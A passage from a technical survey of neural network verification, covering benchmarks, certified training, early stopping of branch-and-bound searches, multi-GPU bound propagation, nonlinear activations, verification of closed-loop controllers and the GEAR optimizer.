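A larger radius ε makes more neurons unstable and their relaxations looser. A first-layer neuron with value c at the centre of the box can move by r in either direction, where r is ε times the sum of its absolute weights. The neuron is unstable if r > |c|, and its triangle then has area (r² − c²)/2. Doubling ε doubles r, so neurons with |c| between r and 2r also become unstable, and the triangles of those already unstable grow at least fourfold in area. Later layers start from these looser bounds, so the effect builds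 up with depth.

ReluSplitter, a benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates the effect of stability. Their program takes an existing instance and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. A small example shows why this makes a proof harder. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − x − 1.8.

The ReLU is always active, so f is 0.2 everywhere and one CROWN pass proves f > 0. Suppose ReLU(x + 2) is replaced with 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has the same value on this interval. Both new neurons are unstable, and the best slope gives a lower bound on f of −0.3. If the search leaves the intermediate bounds unchanged, it must split both neurons in every branch, which takes seven subproblems instead of one.

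α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 ReluSplitter instances, NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94. These totals combine original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones had three times the time limit, so they do not measure how much difficulty the rewriting added.

### Sixty thousand properties

Training can also make neurons stable. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which includes interval bounds in the training loss so that the learned weights keep those bounds tight. He then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

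| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

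Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (4.99 percent) timed out. On the wide network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 14.33 percent timed out. The timeouts alone took about 832 hours of computing, or almost 35 days on one machine.

Verification timed out far less often on the CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger radius, 8/255, than on those trained for 2/255, although a larger radius makes any fixed network harder to verify. Part of the reason is that the 8/255 networks misclassify more than 40 percent of the images, which a verifier can rule out immediately. But even among correctly classified images, the timeout rate for the narrower network was 2.3 percent at 8/255 and 7.9 percent at 2/255. Training for the larger radius probably penalizes loose interval bounds more strongly, which leaves fewer unstable neurons but also lowers accuracy.

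The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower one's. But if every image that timed out is robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 percent and the narrower one 72.62. The ranges between certified accuracy and this upper limit also overlap for the other two pairs of networks. Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck for this kind of training, because better networks have little practical value if nobody can verify their guarantees in a reasonable time.

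For the competition he drew ten instances from each network: four that α,β-CROWN had solved within 100 seconds, three that it had solved in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. With an average limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

### Stopping a hopeless run

A run that is going to time out normally still uses its whole time limit.

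Such a run can look unlikely to finish long before it ends. Suppose a subproblem has a lower bound of −1, and each further level of splits raises the bound by 0.05. The search then needs 20 more levels, or about two million subproblems. At the 2,250 subproblems per second that β-CROWN reached on the Base network, that takes about 15 minutes. If 1,000 such subproblems are open, the search takes about 11 days.

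In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), Kaulen, König and Hoos study when to stop a run early. Stopping early is always sound, because the verifier answers "unknown", but it loses a result if the search would have found one. In Kaulen's certified-training runs, a fixed limit of 100 seconds would have saved about 750 hours on the 2,994 runs that timed out. It would also have stopped the runs that finished between 100 and 1,000 seconds, which occurred on all six networks. A useful rule therefore has to distinguish slow runs from those that will time out, for example by how quickly the lower bound rises and how many subproblems remain open.

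Changing the search order helps mainly when the property is false. The search in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) first visits the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. A variant sometimes visits less likely ones in case the estimate is wrong.

### Memory on the GPU

Memory sets a firm limit on network size because standard implementations of bound propagation keep the network's weights and the backward pass's coefficient matrices on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. That layer's weights take about 4 GB, and bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs used up to 26.8 GB, more than the 24 GB on the competition's largest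 GPU.

Two methods for training large models have been adapted to share the load between two GPUs. *Tensor parallelism* divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices, and it halved peak memory to 13.5 GB per GPU. But the adapted version computes some intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic, to avoid sending data between the GPUs. On a small network with one pair of divided layers, the result matched ordinary CROWN. With two pairs, the bounds moved by 2.5 to 5.6, and with three pairs by more than 700. The bounds remained sound, but bounds that loose can't prove anything useful.

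*Fully sharded data parallelism* splits only the weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer just before the pass needs it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide fully connected networks. With this method, α,β-CROWN's search completed a proof on the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks. Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage over a single GPU, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that this was because the two setups were processing different workloads. They then gave both setups the same number of subproblems per round to make the peak-memory figures comparable.

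Dividing the weights among GPUs saves only a limited amount of memory, because every GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. During the branch-and-bound search, the slopes α took more memory than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore name the slopes, which their method does not divide, as the main target for future work.

### The distance to large language models

The networks in these results are all far smaller than a large language model. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 28 GB for its weights alone in 32-bit numbers. For an input of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), with 4,096 numbers per token, one layer holds about 4 million values. A matrix that links every value in one layer to every value in another has about 1.7 × 10¹³ entries, or 67 terabytes. A verifier could compute the matrix in slices, but the total computation would still be enormous.

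More memory would not tighten loose bounds. The ViT networks have two or three layers and are about 90,000 times smaller than the language model in this example. Each pixel could change by only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 instances. Attention, which combines information from different parts of a Transformer's input, multiplies computed values together, and linear bounds on a product of two uncertain values are loose.

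A useful property for a language model is also hard to write down. The competition's safeNLP benchmark is based on two safety problems, chatbots hiding that they are not human and chatbots giving harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier checks only this small classifier, over a box containing the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. A proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box. *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper by NeuralSAT's developers that Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards verifying large GPT models.

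### Functions other than ReLU

Many networks use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, tanh or GELU, which is common in Transformers. Linear bound propagation handles these because it needs only one line below the curve and one above it. Branch and bound is harder to extend to them, because a ReLU splits naturally at 0 into two exactly linear pieces, while a sine curve, for example, has no obvious place to split and remains nonlinear on both sides.

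*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added GenBaB to α,β-CROWN. GenBaB can split a neuron at any point p between its bounds l and u, and it chooses the p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the split. Finding the best p during the search would take too long, so GenBaB computes it in advance for a grid of l and u values and stores the results in a table. The search then uses the entry closest to the actual bounds. The table depends only on the model, so the same table can be used for every input region.

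Some operations take two inputs, such as the products in a Transformer, and some values feed several nonlinear operations at once. GenBaB therefore splits the range of a value rather than an operation, and adds up the areas for every operation that uses the value. Splitting a value z at a point p adds the constraint z ≤ p or z ≥ p, which enters the bound through a multiplier β, as a ReLU split does. GenBaB chooses which value to split by estimating the improvement from each candidate with linear bounds from earlier passes, which avoids a full new pass for each one.

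The improvement was largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, GenBaB raised the share of instances verified from 4 to 60 percent. Shi and colleagues also applied it to networks that predict how to run an electric power grid. In the competition's version of that problem, extra layers use squares, sines and cosines to compute how far a prediction violates the physical constraints. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances in 2026.

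The completeness proof for ReLU networks relies on splitting each ReLU into two linear pieces. It does not carry over to curved functions, because no finite number of splits makes a curve exactly linear. For example, the closest parallel lines that enclose z² on a range of width w are w²/4 apart. Halving the range cuts this gap to a quarter. On the range from −1 to 1 the gap starts at 1, and it takes 32 equal pieces to bring it below 0.001.

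If the minimum of f is above 0, enough splits will in principle make the relaxation errors smaller than that margin and complete the proof. If the minimum is below 0, a neighbourhood of inputs violates the property, so a fine enough search can find one. If the minimum is exactly 0, the property f > 0 is false but may fail at only a single input, and the search can run forever without finding it. In practice, properties that hold by a tiny margin are hard to verify because the number of pieces grows as the margin shrinks.

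### Controllers that run in a loop

A network that controls a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. Analysing the network and the vehicle separately can lose track of how the vehicle's state and the network's output depend on each other. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs −x, and the next state is x plus half the output. The next state is then x/2, so after ten steps the state is within 0.001 of zero. Interval arithmetic that treats the state and the output as independent gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, and about −58 to 58 after ten.

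*Closing the Loop* keeps the controller connected to the equations of motion by putting both, for every time step, into a single graph. It aims to prove that every trajectory reaches a goal and none enters an unsafe region. Its interface, RAIL, encloses each nonlinear equation between two linear functions with adjustable slopes, so bound propagation can treat the equation like an activation function. Its search, CLIPPER, then splits either a neuron in the controller or the range of a state variable at some time step. Some earlier solvers that analysed both parts together encoded them as a MIP, which does not scale to large controllers. Others, such as CORA, used the same abstractions for the network as for the equations of motion, which limited how well they could analyse the network. The paper reports significant improvements over the earlier solvers.

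Another approach needs only one time step. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that works like stored energy. If V falls at every step within a region that the system cannot leave, the system settles at its target. The verifier checks that V(x) − V(next x) > 0 on a network that combines the controller, the equations of motion and V. This difference is 0 at the target, so the verifier has to leave out a small area around it. The lsnc-relu benchmark leaves out this area for a model of a quadrotor drone by testing states in which V lies between two limits. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances.

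α,β-CROWN also settled all 12 instances of cersyve, which tests safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and all 50 of a benchmark on adaptive cruise control. The 2026 tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues explains how to use the tool for control problems. These systems have few state variables, so the search can split the input region.

### Global optimization with the same bounds

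*GEAR* uses linear bound propagation to find the minimum of a nonlinear function under nonlinear constraints, with no neural network involved. A verifier compares each lower bound with 0, but an optimizer has no fixed threshold, so GEAR compares its bounds with the best feasible value found so far. It therefore needs a good search for feasible points, which it runs in batches on the GPU.

GEAR includes the constraints in the lower bound using multipliers, as β-CROWN does with splits. In the earlier example of finding the smallest x in [0, 1] with x ≥ 1/2, a multiplier of 1 turns the objective into x + (1/2 − x). This equals 1/2 everywhere, so the bound is exact. GEAR also uses each constraint's linear bound to shrink the box, much as Clip-and-Verify does. It has tighter linear bounds for products, quotients and powers, which are rare in neural networks but common in optimization.

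On 505 test problems with a limit of 180 seconds each, GEAR solved 421 and Gurobi, the best of six other solvers, solved 401. GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not. GEAR also solved 16 problems for which none of the other six solvers certified an answer, and all 16 contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric functions. GEAR's developers ran the comparison, and it compares a GPU program with CPU solvers, so the lead of 20 problems over Gurobi is weaker evidence than the 16 problems that only GEAR solved.

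GEAR's bound for each box is looser than that of a full LP relaxation, but GEAR makes up for this by processing many boxes at once. According to its developers, this works best on strongly nonlinear problems with a low or moderate number of variables, and less well on large structured models. GEAR requires every variable to be continuous and to have finite limits, so it cannot solve the mixed-integer problems that commercial solvers are often used for.
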